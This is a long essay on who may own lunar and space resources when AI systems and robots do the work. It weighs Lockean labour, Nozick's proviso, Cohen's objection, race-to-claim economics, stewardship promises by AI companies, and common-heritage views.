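In *Space Squatters Will Open the Final Frontier*, the historian Rainer Zitelmann (2026) argues that land in space should belong to those who can afford to get there, develop it and use it. His model is the squatters of the American West, who built homes and farms without legal title and later persuaded legislators to recognise their ownership. He thinks the case is stronger in space because settlers would displace nobody. If SpaceX builds permanent settlements on Mars, Zitelmann would give it an area about the size of Singapore, or 1/200,000 of the planet's surface, to reward the pioneer while leaving room for others. The company could then raise money by selling shares in the land.

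Zitelmann's *What history can teach us about the future of property rights in space* (2026) extends the idea to work done by machines. He imagines a rule under which whoever begins mining an asteroid may claim all of it, and whoever begins building on Mars may claim the surrounding land, even if robots do the building. He quotes the economist Hernando de Soto, who wrote that the squatters believed their labour, not formal paper titles, gave land its value and established ownership.

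In *John Locke on How Things That Are No One's Property Become Someone's* (2017), a post on his blog Supply-Side Liberal, the economist Miles Kimball predicted that others would almost surely treat the first lasting settlement on Mars as owning its site and the few kilometres around it that the settlers regularly used.

A plot the size of Singapore is tiny on Mars, but at the lunar south pole it would be as large as three of NASA's nine candidate landing areas. Locke's premises also do not always lead to permanent ownership. The philosopher Rebecca Lowe starts from them in Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights* and proposes temporary plots on the Moon. She thinks it would be wrong to stop the few who can get there from acquiring land, and also wrong to let them shut out everyone else for good.

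### Whose labour it is when robots dig

Locke's argument favours the robots' owner. He wrote that "the Grass my Horse has bit; the Turfs my Servant has cut" became his property, just like the ore he dug himself. A company that owns its robots has at least as good a claim to what they dig as Locke had to the grass his horse bit.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, reaches a similar result through the legal rule of accession, under which the owner of a thing also owns what is closely connected to it, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. In one of his examples, a corporation tells an AI system to make a profit, and the system sets up a business that the corporation knows nothing about. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns AI agents that other AI agents create without instructions. Fagan disagrees, and would assign them and their earnings to the original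 owner as long as someone can trace the connection. If nobody can, he would generally let the first person to gain control own them. But Fagan wants to preserve incentives and prevent tax avoidance, whereas Locke was trying to show who deserves what.

Labour might deserve reward because work is unpleasant or because it produces useful things. On the first view, a company whose robots do the digging has earned very little. Nozick raised this doubt about cartoon characters who make flowers without effort. On the second view, it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine did the work. The second view seems better, since few people think a skilled potter has a weaker claim to her pots than a clumsy one who has to work harder.

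A more serious problem is that Locke relied on labour to limit property as well as to create it. "No Mans Labour could subdue, or appropriate all", he wrote, and no man could consume more than a small part. Holdings would therefore stay modest without anyone enforcing a limit. Servants and horses already let a man appropriate more than his own labour allowed, but they were scarce and had to be fed. Robots that build more robots could remove Locke's limit, as well as Vattel's limit on what a nation may claim.

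The ice might instead belong to the AI system. *John Locke's Theory of Property*, an essay on how to interpret the chapter, describes labour in Locke's sense as a creative and purposeful act. An AI system that surveys a crater, chooses the site and designs the mine fits this description better than a shareholder does. A writer in Scientific American has suggested that intelligent machines should perhaps be able to hold copyright. But Locke argued that people own the product of their labour because they own themselves. By that reasoning, the company owns the ice if it owns the AI system, but needs the system's agreement to keep the ice if the system owns itself. Locke's argument cannot settle whether the system owns itself, because it starts from self-ownership and has no criterion for which kinds of being have it.

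People whose writing, images and code a company used to train its AI system might also claim a share. Locke listed many of the workers behind a loaf of bread, including those who broke in the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber for the plough, to show that labour contributes far more than nature does. He did not suggest that the ox-trainer owned part of the loaf, and presumably somebody had already paid the ox-trainer. Earlier payment also answers claims from the company's engineers and from people who sold it data, but not from people whose work it copied without permission or payment.

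A defender of the company could point out that copying leaves the writers with everything they had, and that each writer contributes very little to a tonne of lunar ice. But the system could not exist without all of their work combined. Their collective contribution may be a better argument for a tax or royalty that benefits the public than for millions of individual shares in a mine.

Others use Locke to support different claims to ownership. Frazier (2026), in *Locke, Meet Claude*, argues that AI tools increasingly become an extension of their users' labour as people tailor them to their own goals. He also complains that large studios use copyright to keep training data from AI developers. Li, in a 2019 master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, starts from the usual view that developers own the AI they create because they put work into it, then proposes "AI socialism".

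### How much one machine can claim

In the late 1990s a company called SpaceDev planned to land robotic prospectors on an asteroid and claim it as private property, but it ran out of money. According to an article quoted on the blog Never Yet Melted (2014), supporters of this "telepossession" pointed to salvage companies that had claimed shipwrecks after exploring them with robots. But a wreck is a single object with clear edges, while the ice in a crater may have none and an asteroid may contain far more than one machine could ever mine.

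Locke's own rule would justify a much smaller claim through the use of machines. Placing a beacon would create no title because it improves nothing. Drilling out a sample would create title to the sample, and running a mine would create title to its ore and the ground being worked. Kimball's few kilometres of regularly used land fit this rule better than Zitelmann's Singapore-sized area, most of which a first settlement would leave untouched for years. Zitelmann could use van der Vossen's argument to say that settlers need room for what they will build later. But a company that expects its factories to double every year could use the same argument to claim the whole planet.

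In *On Mack on Locke on Property*, the philosopher Peter Vallentyne argues that mixing labour helps to justify a claim only where social convention treats it as a way of making one. This would explain why nobody can work out a boundary from digging alone. It also makes the boundary depend on other people, but a company alone at the lunar pole has nobody there to form a convention with. Locke warned that people without a common judge are biased in their own cases.

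Locke's limit on waste would not restrain such a company much. Ice in a permanently dark crater keeps for a very long time, and Locke saw no wrong in hoarding things that last, however large the hoard. Sunlight falling on bare ground is already going to waste by his standard, so a company that covers the ground with solar panels could say it was reducing waste. It could store some of the energy and use the rest to run computers, and it would always have more work for them.

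Frazier runs into the same difficulty with scarce computing power. He expects the firms that control it to use it, so he asks what spoilage would mean there, then turns to whether researchers and others would still have enough, which is a question about the proviso. The limit on waste would still apply to idle land. If a company fenced five craters and mined only one, Locke would let others take the other four. But if robots were cheap enough, the company could keep a digger running in each crater.

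### A fenced ice deposit and three baselines

Suppose a firm fences the only good ice deposit near a landing area and sells water there for $250,000 a tonne, which costs it $50,000 a tonne to produce. Six years later a second base arrives, needing 100 tonnes a year. It could bring water from Earth for $1 million a tonne or, if the deposit were open, dig its own for $300,000 a tonne. In this invented example, how much the base gains by buying the firm's water depends on the baseline, the situation we compare its position with.

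If the baseline is that nobody ever uses the ice, the base would have to bring all its water from Earth. Buying from the firm saves the base $75 million a year, so the firm's claim passes easily. It would still pass if the firm charged $999,000 a tonne.

Nozick's baseline is open use, where the deposit stays unowned and anyone may dig. The base now saves only $5 million a year by buying from the firm. The claim still passes, but it would fail at any price above $300,000 a tonne unless the firm compensated the base in some other way. If better machines would later have let the base dig for $100,000 a tonne, the ceiling would fall to that level and the firm's original price would be too high. A court applying the test would have to estimate the costs of a mine that nobody built. Locke's proviso, read strictly, is harder to meet, because buying cheap water does not give the base a deposit of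 its own, and the firm can cut off the supply.

Under shared ownership, the firm's claim fails at any price unless the other owners agree before the firm puts up the fence. They could ask for part of its $200,000 profit on each tonne. They might include people who will never go to the Moon and who lose nothing under the other two baselines. Simberg (2019), who advocates property rights on celestial bodies, rejects any duty to share. He gives the example of someone selling lunar oxygen to Elon Musk for a trip to Mars, and ridicules the idea that the sale should benefit Botswana.

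The example also reverses Locke's estimate that labour accounts for nine-tenths of the value of the earth's useful products. Water at the pole is worth up to $1 million a tonne to the base and costs $50,000 to produce, so the firm's work accounts for about a twentieth of its value. The rest comes from the ice being there and the Earth being far away. The firm could fairly reply that $50,000 leaves out years of research and failed missions, but it would have to show that these cost an enormous amount to bring labour's share up to nine-tenths.

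### Cohen's objection and the libertarian reply

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, objected that Nozick had no good reason to compare private ownership only with open use. He imagined two people, A and B, who live off common land. A gets *m* bushels of wheat from it and B gets *n*. Then A takes all the land and organises the work better. He pays B a wage of *n* + *p* bushels and keeps *m* + *q*, where *p* is zero or more and *q* is greater than *p*. B gets at least as much wheat as before, so A's taking the land passes Nozick's test.

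But B might have been just as good an organiser. If he had taken the land first, he would have had *n* + *q*, and A would have had *m* + *p*. Cohen asked why B should have to accept a rule of "first come, first served", especially if he had held back out of consideration for A. If B were the better organiser, both of them might have had more wheat with B in charge, but Nozick's test would still let A keep him out. A would pass the test even if he had no talent and paid B to plan everything. Cohen added that if the test counts only wheat, it ignores what B loses by having to take A's orders.

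This objection matters more when machines do the work. In Cohen's example, A needs B's labour and has to pay for it. The philosopher Michael Otsuka, quoted in Mises Wire, makes the same point about a whole society, arguing that Nozick's proviso would let one person take all the land if she hired everyone else at wages that left them no worse off. A first mover with enough robots would not need to hire anyone, so it would have to compensate people through cheap goods or direct payments, or argue that they had lost nothing. Cohen thought that Nozick would have to accept a bleak version of that last argument, in which people who died because nobody wanted their labour would have died without private property too.

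Cohen also pointed out that Nozick assumed the world was open to the first taker. If A and B owned the land jointly from the start, B could refuse A's plan even though it would benefit him, and hold out for a larger share.

Libertarians reply that joint ownership would leave people unable to do anything without everyone else's permission, since almost every action uses some part of the world. Cohen admitted that this seems inconsistent with real self-ownership, but said that workers without property are in a similar position because they need an employer's permission to use the means of production. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition*, published in *Libertarian Papers*, answers that private property makes self-ownership empty only in the peculiar case of two people, one of whom owns everything, whereas joint ownership does so in every case. This answer is good for an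 economy with many employers but weaker for the second lunar base, which has only one local supplier of water and cannot easily go elsewhere.

Nozick could also have replied that believers in collective ownership must explain how a group came to own anything. Cohen's objection may also rule out too much, because if every reasonable alternative counts as a baseline, somebody would always have done better under one of them. Cohen accepted that almost certainly no economic system could pass such a test, and concluded that people should stop judging economic systems this way. A libertarian could answer that a weaker test is more useful than one that nothing can pass. But that does not explain why the weaker test should compare the fenced deposit with open use rather than with an equal division of the ice.

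Other libertarians have changed the proviso or dropped it. Mack (2002), in *Self-ownership, Marxism, and egalitarianism*, proposed a version that protects people's ability to use their own powers in the world, so owners may not use their property to disable those powers. Palomino Flores (2020) objects that Mack's version does not answer Cohen, because a system of collective property could satisfy it too. Jan Narveson rejects any proviso. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* accepts self-ownership and a version of the proviso, but concludes that nobody has ever appropriated a natural resource.

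In an essay for Liberty Fund (2013), Vallentyne treats much of this as a dispute about how much compensation a taker owes. Narveson's view implies that the firm with the fenced deposit owes the second base nothing for taking the ice. Nozick's open-use test requires the firm to leave the base no worse off than if the base had dug its own water at $300,000 a tonne. Vallentyne thinks the firm must leave everyone else an equally valuable share, and sees little reason why people should not share equally in the benefits of things nobody made.

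## The argument that an early claim benefits everyone or stops a rival

Instead of showing that it deserves the ice, a first mover could argue that everyone is better off when somebody owns a resource early, that it will look after the resource for humanity, or that a worse rival will otherwise take it. These are predictions, so simple economics and the record of earlier races for land can help test them.

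### Secure title, investment and overuse

*Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (Demsetz, 1967) gives the standard economic case for ownership. When anyone may hunt on a piece of land, a hunter who kills an extra animal keeps all of it, while the loss falls on everyone who hunts there later, so nobody has much reason to leave animals to breed. The hunters could agree to hold back, but all of them would have to accept the deal and somebody would have to police it. An owner who can keep others out bears the loss from overhunting and gets the benefit of restraint.

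Demsetz's evidence came from the Canadian fur trade. A missionary who wintered with the Montagnais people near Quebec in 1633–34 left no record of private landholding. Hunting increased once Europeans began buying furs, and by the early eighteenth century families in the area were marking off their own territories. Some families on the Labrador Peninsula divided their land into quarters, hunted a different one each year and kept a tract in the middle as a reserve. No similar system developed on the south-western plains, where the animals had little commercial value and wandered too far for boundaries to be much use. Demsetz concluded that people create property rights when the gains exceed the cost of enforcing them.

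The same could happen with lunar ice. If two bases shared a deposit, each would want to dig quickly before the other took the best of it. Ownership might also attract investors. CEI's *Homesteading the Final Frontier* attributes the difficulty of raising money for ventures beyond Earth to the lack of clear property rights. In a model in Lueck and Miceli's *Property Law*, an investor who expects a 50 per cent chance of losing the output needs twice the return to justify investing. But Lueck and Miceli also cite a survey that found quite limited evidence that secure title raises investment in developing countries. The effect is hard to measure, partly because investment can also influence who gets secure title.

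This argument supports ownership by somebody, but not necessarily by the first arrival. Demsetz's own illustration begins with plots of land handed out at random. The owner also does not need to keep the resource forever. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the first thirty years of a steady income make up about 94 per cent of its present value, so a thirty-year lease would give a mining company almost as much reason to build as a permanent title. If the income grew by 5 per cent a year, the share would be about 75 per cent.

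The owner could also be a group. Lueck and Miceli distinguish open access, where nobody can keep anyone out, from common property, where a group excludes outsiders and may limit what its own members take. Some villages limited how many animals each household could graze on the common pasture. Demsetz's example of overhunted land involved open access, so it is little evidence of how well several bases could run a mine together.

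### What a race for title costs

A rule that gives title to the first arrival encourages people to arrive too early. The economist Yoram Barzel showed this for inventions in 1968, and Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* applies Barzel's reasoning to land. In Haddock's example, a farmer's resources earn 200 a year in the East. The amount they would earn on an empty western plot rises by 10 every year as the western population grows, and reaches 200 in some future year.

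The best time to move is the year when the two farms earn the same. But the western plot will be worth much more later, so some farmer would move a year early, and earn only 190, to claim it first. Another would move two years early to beat him. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, somebody ends up moving ten years too early, when the plot earns only 100. The losses over those ten years cancel out all the later gains, so opening up the new land makes nobody richer, an outcome economists call rent dissipation.

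In the American West, the Homestead Act of 1862 let settlers get 160 acres almost free by living on the land and farming it for five years. Economists including Anderson and Hill, in *The Race for Property Rights* (1990), criticised homesteading as a wasteful race. The government had also tried auctions, but squatters scared off other bidders and got land at the minimum price, according to Whitney's university lecture notes, *Economics 357*.

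Douglas Allen replied that early settlement was useful to the United States because it helped secure the territory. That may be right, but Native Americans lost the land that the United States secured. Lueck and Miceli report that economists still disagree about how much value the race wasted.

Haddock wrote in 1986 that commercial mining on the Moon within his lifetime would not surprise him. He considered first possession especially wasteful for places like the Moon, which people can identify long before they are worth using. Wood-Osterwald (2026), in *The surprising case for space mining*, thinks mining in space could begin within five to ten years, but that the materials are unlikely to compete on cost with those mined on Earth. A company might therefore put machines on a lunar ridge years before it had enough customers to justify them, just to get there first.

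Haddock preferred auctions. If companies bid for a site in advance, the winner can wait until the site is worth developing. A time limit on title also helps, because it reduces the reward for arriving early. But an auction needs a seller whose right to sell the bidders accept, and nobody has that right on the Moon. Haddock noted that states would compete to become the seller, so the race would continue among governments.

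First possession works better when nobody yet knows what there is to claim. In *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource*, Leonard and Libecap studied water rights in the western United States, especially Colorado, where settlers did not know the best places to divert a stream. They found that giving rights to early users encouraged people to search for good sites, and judged the system efficient and fair compared with the feasible alternatives. By the same reasoning, a company that finds ice by drilling might deserve some right to that deposit. It has a weaker case for the sunlit ridge, which anyone can find on a map.

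Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied the economics of racing to interstellar colonization. He assumed that nobody could enforce ownership of an empty star system, so whoever landed first would get it. After many generations, the colonists at the frontier would be those who moved at the highest speed they could sustain. Each system at the very front would send out many probes, but on average only one would survive to settle another system. Hanson compared this expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

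Hanson's result requires many independent colonists with different aims. A single first mover that controlled all its probes would have no reason to race against itself. Secure property rights could also slow the rush, although Hanson warned in a mailing-list post that catching anyone who slipped ahead of the main wave would take enormous resources.

### A contest for a prize worth 100

In a simple model called a Tullock contest, the waste depends on who is competing. Suppose a resource is worth 100 to whoever wins it, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Rivals can't recover their effort, whether they win or lose.

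If two rivals have equal costs, each spends 25. Neither can do better by changing its spending while the other still spends 25. A rival that raised its spending to 36 would win 59 per cent of the time instead of 50, but its expected gain after costs would fall from 25 to about 23. Cutting its spending to 16 would also leave it with about 23. For N equal rivals, total spending is 100 × (N − 1)/N, so two rivals spend 50 in total and ten spend 90.

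Now suppose AI cuts one rival's costs to a tenth of the other's. Let *x* be the leader's effort and *y* the follower's, with each unit costing the leader 0.1 and the follower 1. Each adds effort until another unit would cost as much as it adds to the expected prize:

- for the leader, 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 0.1
- for the follower, 100*x*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1

Dividing the second equation by the first gives *x* = 10*y*. Each side spends about 8.3, but the leader makes ten times as much effort as the other side.

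| Rivals | Total spending | Strongest rival's chance of winning | Its expected gain after costs | Expected gain of each other rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two with equal costs | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Ten with equal costs | 90 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Two, one with a tenth of the other's costs | 17 | 91% | 83 | 0.8 |
| Two, one with a hundredth of the other's costs | 2 | 99% | 98 | 0.01 |

A large AI lead could therefore prevent most of the waste, but the leader would get almost all of the benefit. The tenfold advantage reduces spending by 33 compared with the contest between equals. It also raises the leader's expected gain by 58 and removes nearly all of the follower's.

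The amount of waste also depends on how quickly the cost of effort rises. According to *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), equal rivals would waste half as much if costs rose with the square of effort, so ten rivals would spend 45. The model counts all spending as waste, but a real race to the Moon might produce better rockets.

A more important problem is that rivals can spend money to get the cost advantage. Lueck and Miceli point out that this spending can bring back the waste that unequal costs would otherwise prevent. If the leader in AI is likely to win the lunar pole, much of the race for it will take place in data centres before anyone lands.

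The company could still argue that granting it title now, while nobody else can compete, would prevent a costly race later. Lueck and Miceli find that the law often assigns ownership when one claimant has a large advantage. But if the government held an auction then, the only capable bidder could win with a very low bid. The public would avoid the cost of a race but give up most of the resource's value.

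### Promises to hold the resource for humanity

The leader might answer that it will share the benefits. AI companies already make similar promises about AI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to use its influence over AGI "for the benefit of all". Anthropic says it develops AI for the "long-term benefit of humanity". A company could easily extend these promises to resources that its AI systems helped it reach.

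A fiduciary must act in another person's interests, as the trustee of a child's inheritance does. A beneficiary can ordinarily demand accounts, sue over a breach and ask a court to replace the trustee. Humanity has no comparable power over an AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which requires directors to balance profit against a stated public benefit. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance, and the public's interest in the benefit does not by itself give directors a duty to the public.

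A non-profit foundation also controls OpenAI, and state attorneys general can enforce the foundation's charitable purposes. This is some protection, but someone in Botswana who thought the company was keeping too much lunar ice would have to persuade an American official to act. The League of Nations mandates had a similar weakness, because their inhabitants could not dismiss the governing power.

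Demsetz gives a reason an owner might look after a resource without promising to. He describes a landowner as a broker between present and future users, because the land is worth more today if people will want it later. A company that expected to sell water for decades would therefore avoid ruining its deposit. But such an owner serves only people who can pay, and gives little weight to the distant future. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, $1 million in fifty years is worth about $8,500 today.

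An article in The Space Review proposes a more definite form of stewardship. The United States would register rights to use sites in space and auction them where claims conflict. Holders would lose their leases if they failed to develop the sites in time, and the government would keep the proceeds in trust until the international community decided who should receive them. This is better than a general promise to benefit humanity because the trust would hold a known sum of money. But the United States would write the rules and choose what to sell, and it would keep holding the money if other countries never agreed on how to divide it.

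A promise to share the benefits would be worth more if it named the beneficiaries, fixed their share and let an outside body inspect the accounts and sue if the company broke it. The best time to ask for these terms is before the company reaches the resource, while it still needs launch licences, investors and public support.

### Taking it before a worse rival does

Governments will probably find the argument that an early claim stops a rival the most persuasive. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that the leader in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, so "the United States must win". *Please don't win the AI race* describes and opposes the same view, that coming second would amount to letting Beijing control the world order. Someone who accepts this reasoning could easily apply it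 to the lunar pole or to orbits.

The United States already leads the world in launches, mass sent to orbit and number of satellites, according to CSET. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought's *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the country around 99 per cent of global launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also consider whether the United States could keep its rivals out of space. It could possibly do this with Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system with interceptors in orbit. An interceptor that could hit a missile soon after launch could presumably also hit a rocket carrying a rival's satellites.

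But a 99 per cent share of launch capacity would not by itself stop others from using the remaining 1 per cent, which might be enough to put a few machines on the Moon. Wood-Osterwald also describes China as SpaceX's closest competitor in developing cheap, reusable rockets. To keep rivals out, the United States would have to use or threaten force. Parrack and Davidson discuss how rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground, or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to become able to dominate space but hold back from doing so.

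The "we" in "if we don't take it" is also ambiguous, because most of the American lead belongs to one company. The economist Alessio Terzi compares SpaceX with the East India Company in research described by the University of Cambridge (2026). In 2025, after Donald Trump threatened SpaceX's government contracts, Elon Musk said he would retire the company's Dragon capsule. Without it, the US government would have had practically no way of its own to reach the International Space Station. Musk soon backed down, but a government that used SpaceX to claim resources before China did could end up depending on SpaceX to reach them.

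To reduce that dependence, a provision in a Senate bill would stop NASA from buying more than half of its launches from one company, according to Payload's *State of the Space Industry 2026*. Companies depend on SpaceX too, including satellite operators that compete with its Starlink network, as The Next Web's *SpaceX is crowding rivals off the rockets they depend on* explains.

Occupying the only usable ridge first may be the least bad option if there is good evidence that a rival is about to take it and shut everyone else out, and no agreement could stop the rival in time. But this justifies only what is needed to keep the rival from closing the site. The first mover could occupy part of the ridge, publish terms on which others may use the rest, and give up its special position once there is a working agreement. If it fences off the whole ridge, everyone else loses the same access they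 would have lost to the rival.

The evidence about the rival's plans also has to be good. Mexico sent its gunboat to Clipperton because of a false rumour about Britain. A government that expects the worst of its rival may treat every landing as the start of a takeover, and the rival can reason the same way. Each then makes claims that seem to confirm the other's fears, even if both would have preferred to share.

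A lead does not always make rivals give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* finds that even a very small lead can deter competitors that cannot overtake. But if firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay, a follower may be able to leap ahead, so competition continues. Secrecy about AI research could therefore keep countries racing when a visible lead would have discouraged those behind.

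Fear can also undo the savings from a lead. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a rival's strength from its motivation, meaning how much it values the prize. Suppose the follower in the earlier contest fears that defeat would threaten its security, so winning is worth 1,000 to it instead of 100. This offsets the leader's tenfold cost advantage, and each side now wins half the time. The leader spends 25 and the follower 250, which raises total spending from about 17 to 275.

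The follower might also turn to sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence in which states sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. A plan to lock rivals out of space could provoke the same response, especially if the rivals thought American interceptors would soon make their nuclear weapons useless. They would then have a reason to attack before the interceptors were ready.

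Guaranteeing the loser a share would make the race less dangerous and less wasteful. If two equal rivals were each guaranteed 40 of the original 100 and competed only for the remaining 20, they would spend 10 between them instead of 50. Parrack and Davidson think the prospect of US dominance in space could shape a grand bargain with China even if no space race happens. Such a bargain would require China to believe that the United States would keep its side after its lead had grown.

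## The argument that unowned resources belong to everyone

A bargain between the United States and China might prevent a race for the lunar pole but still leave most of the world with nothing. People who object to this often say the Moon belongs to everyone. They could mean that anyone may use it, that no claim to it is final yet, that whoever takes part of it must pay everyone else, or that humanity should manage it together. A company with machines on a lunar ridge would have quite different obligations under each view.

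### What Grotius left open to all

The classic defence of open access is *The Freedom of the Seas* (Grotius, 1609). The directors of the Dutch East India Company had asked Hugo Grotius, a lawyer, to argue against Portugal's claim to the sole right to sail to the East Indies. Grotius argued that nobody can own the sea, because property begins when somebody occupies a thing and nobody can enclose an ocean. A ship's passage also leaves the water just as useful to the next ship, and he thought that anything that can serve one person and still suffice for everyone else should stay common forever.

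The philosopher Eric Mack, writing in Liberty Fund's *The Free See*, reads Grotius as holding that a person can acquire an unowned thing only by taking possession of it, and only if other people's use would interfere with his own. The sea meets neither condition, but a lunar ridge meets both, because a company can occupy it and two sets of solar panels cannot stand on the same spot. Grotius accepted private fields for much the same reason, since there was not enough land for everyone to use it freely. So in his theory, the scarcity that makes people want to keep the lunar pole common counts in favour of property.

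Grotius limited what an occupier could take. He allowed someone to fence off a small inlet as a fishpond, but thought it would be an outrage for anyone to take a large stretch of sea out of public use, even if they were able to. He also kept the Roman limits on building on the shore. Under these rules, the company could put panels on part of the ridge, but it would have to leave room for others to land and pass, and it would lose its claim to the ground when it left.

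Grotius thought anyone could use force against a person who closed off something common to all, if no court could settle the dispute. He urged the Dutch to fight "not only for your own liberty, but for that of the human race". Within a few years he was defending the Dutch East India Company's exclusive contracts with spice-growing islands against English traders who quoted his own book. A first mover could likewise leave the Moon open to all while controlling the only landing pad and the only supply of water.

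### Kant's provisional claims

In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Immanuel Kant reasoned that to call a thing mine is to tell everyone else to keep off it. That gives them a duty they did not have before, and only a common will, which makes law for everyone alike, has the authority to impose it; one person's will does not. But if nobody could hold anything until such a law existed, useful things would go unused. Kant therefore let the first taker keep a thing provisionally, in anticipation of a common legal order.

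Tan (2025), in *What is Provisional Possession?*, describes a disagreement among scholars about how much a provisional claim is worth. Some think, much as Locke did, that the first taker already has something close to a full right, which the state merely protects. Others think the legal order has to settle who owns what in the first place. Tan argues that coming first carries some weight, but only as the start of a title that a law binding everyone must complete.

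On either reading, Kant asks more of the company than Locke does. Digging would not help it much, because Kant regarded work on the land as only a sign of possession and thought that signs that took less effort would do. A licence from Washington would not settle the matter, because acquisition remains provisional until the agreement includes the whole human race. The company could hold off rivals who refused to accept any common law. But once others were willing to set up a legal order, it would have to submit its claim to that order without stalling, because only its willingness to do so distinguished the claim from mere force.

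The weak point is how much a first mover could hold under a provisional claim. Kant let a claim extend as far as the taker could defend it, which on a coast meant the range of a cannon. A first mover with enough robots might be able to defend the whole Moon, and its claim could last for centuries if no common order emerged.

Kant also tied common possession to the shape of the Earth. People on a globe cannot keep spreading out without meeting, so they need a shared law, which they might never need on an endless plain. This reasoning fits a landing area 15 kilometres across very well, but it fits distant galaxies less well because the settlers there might never meet, even though they would all have set out from the same planet.

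### Paying everyone else for a share

Left-libertarians hold that people own themselves and what they make, but that nobody made the land. Thomas Paine wrote in 1797 that every landowner therefore owes the community a ground rent. In 1879 the American economist Henry George turned this into a detailed proposal to tax the whole rental value of bare land, but not buildings or wages.

The philosopher Hillel Steiner would apply the idea worldwide, with owners paying the value of their sites, minus any improvements, into a global fund. His *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources* (2009) concludes that everyone has a right to an unconditional initial grant of capital. *Left-Libertarianism and Global Justice* also proposes a global fund, which would collect competitive rent, meaning the price that supply and demand would set for the rights a taker has claimed. It presents both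 sides of a disagreement about whether to divide the money equally or in a way that gives everyone the same effective opportunity for a good life. Michael Otsuka favours equal opportunity, under which someone with a serious disability could be due a larger share.

Suppose another company would pay $8 million a year for the bare ridge. The company already there would then owe that amount each year, whatever it earned, and could keep all the value its machines added. Each of the world's eight billion people would receive a tenth of a cent a year. The payment would matter far more if the company had claimed a large part of the solar system's sunlight.

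When one party is far ahead, competitive rent has the same weakness as an early auction, because without other bidders the price is close to nothing. But a rent reassessed every year would rise as rivals became able to use the site.

The size of the debt also depends on what counts as a resource. Fried points out in *Left Libertarianism* that the narrowest definition amounts to a land tax that would probably change little in the United States. The broadest is at least as egalitarian as John Rawls's theory, which accepts inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Automation could move a society from the first outcome towards the second without any change of principle, because a growing share of income may come from scarce sites and materials as robots make labour cheap.

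### Managing the resource together

Payment alone would still let the company decide what happens to the ridge. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that technically advanced states could soon divide the deep seabed and its minerals among themselves, and proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind. Under this principle nobody may own the area, states manage it through a joint body, and everyone shares the benefits, including countries that cannot reach it. States must also use the area only for peaceful purposes and take later generations into account. States have since written the principle into the law of the seabed and into the 1979 Moon Agreement, which few have joined.

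The company would therefore need to get permission before starting, follow rules that other countries had helped write, and hand over part of the proceeds. This is the most demanding of the four views, and it gives countries without rockets a say from the start in whether and where anyone mines. Common Wealth notes that it also allows redistribution between countries that can reach space and countries that cannot, which probably explains much of the support for it and much of the opposition.

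### The claim that space has no natives

Many advocates of settling space accept that colonialism was a terrible wrong, but say that space is different because nobody lives there. The argument is serious because colonisers killed people, drove them off their land and overrode their laws, and a company on the Moon would find nobody to treat that way. Calling a mine in an empty crater the same offence could also make the losses of colonised peoples seem smaller than they were. Even the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who wrote a book against space expansion, concedes that it would be colonialism "without imperialism and without guilt".

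Utrata, in *What's Wrong with Outer Space Colonialism?*, replies that calling a place empty already treats it as territory that somebody could own. People everywhere, including astronomers and navigators, use the Moon as a source of light. Nobody owns that light, so anyone can object when satellites or cities spoil the view. Dividing the Moon's surface into plots would give the owners a right to keep others off, which some authority would have to enforce. Utrata draws on Robert Nichols, who argued that colonisers turned land into property in the act of taking it. Many of the peoples who lost the land had never thought of it as something to own.

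Utrata goes too far in suggesting that space is empty only to someone who already sees it as potential territory. A person can notice that nobody lives on the Moon without wanting to own it, and a mine at the bottom of a dark crater would not affect the moonlight anyone sees. But Utrata's reply does expose a gap in the argument. Claiming an uninhabited place may still keep people out, even though it drives nobody out. Mexico, for example, thought it had lost something at Clipperton, although the island had no native inhabitants.

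Utrata also mentions harms on Earth, such as rocket emissions and the displacement of Indigenous and other vulnerable communities for launch sites. These harms have victims whether or not anyone lives on the Moon, but they are mainly reasons to change how and where companies launch, and bear less on who may own lunar ground.

### Those who are not there to object

If exclusion is the harm, those who arrive late or not at all are most at risk. Most states cannot launch anything into space, and some of them may want a lunar site in thirty years, when early arrivals could already hold the best sites. Open Lunar Foundation's *The Moon* warns that the first to arrive could also set the rules, for example by drawing a perimeter around a nuclear reactor and making everyone else stay outside it.

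Future people cannot bid, vote or sue. Nobody can calculate an equal share for everyone who will ever live, because nobody knows how many people there will be. A yearly rent avoids part of this problem, since each generation can collect it during its own lifetime. But it doesn't compensate later generations for ice the company has already used up, so the company would also need to set something aside for them.

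Scientists want some places left as they are. Ice in the Moon's dark craters may preserve a record of comet impacts going back billions of years, and the far side is sheltered from Earth's radio noise. Mining could destroy that record, and a busy base could introduce radio noise, however much rent the owner paid.

For some communities the Moon is an ancestor or a sacred being. In December 2023 the president of the Navajo Nation, Buu Nygren, asked NASA to delay the launch of a private lander carrying cremated human remains. NASA answered that it did not control the lander's cargo, and the rocket took off in January.

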